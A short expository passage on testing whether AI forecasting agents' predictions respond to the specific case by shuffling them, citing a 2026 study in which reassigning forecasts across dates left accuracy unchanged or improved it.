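Shuffling predictions can also show whether they respond to the particular case. *RAP* (2026) tested AI agents that forecast which research topics would gain attention. Reassigning each agent's forecasts to different dates left their accuracy almost unchanged or improved it, in one case from 34.7% to 37.3%. The agents' forecasts varied from date to date, but the variation didn't help predict when attention would shift. An analyst can similarly shuffle a system's predictions among the ideas within each project.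 If the hit rate hardly falls, its predictions may reflect which projects tend to succeed, but they don't distinguish good ideas from bad ones within a project.
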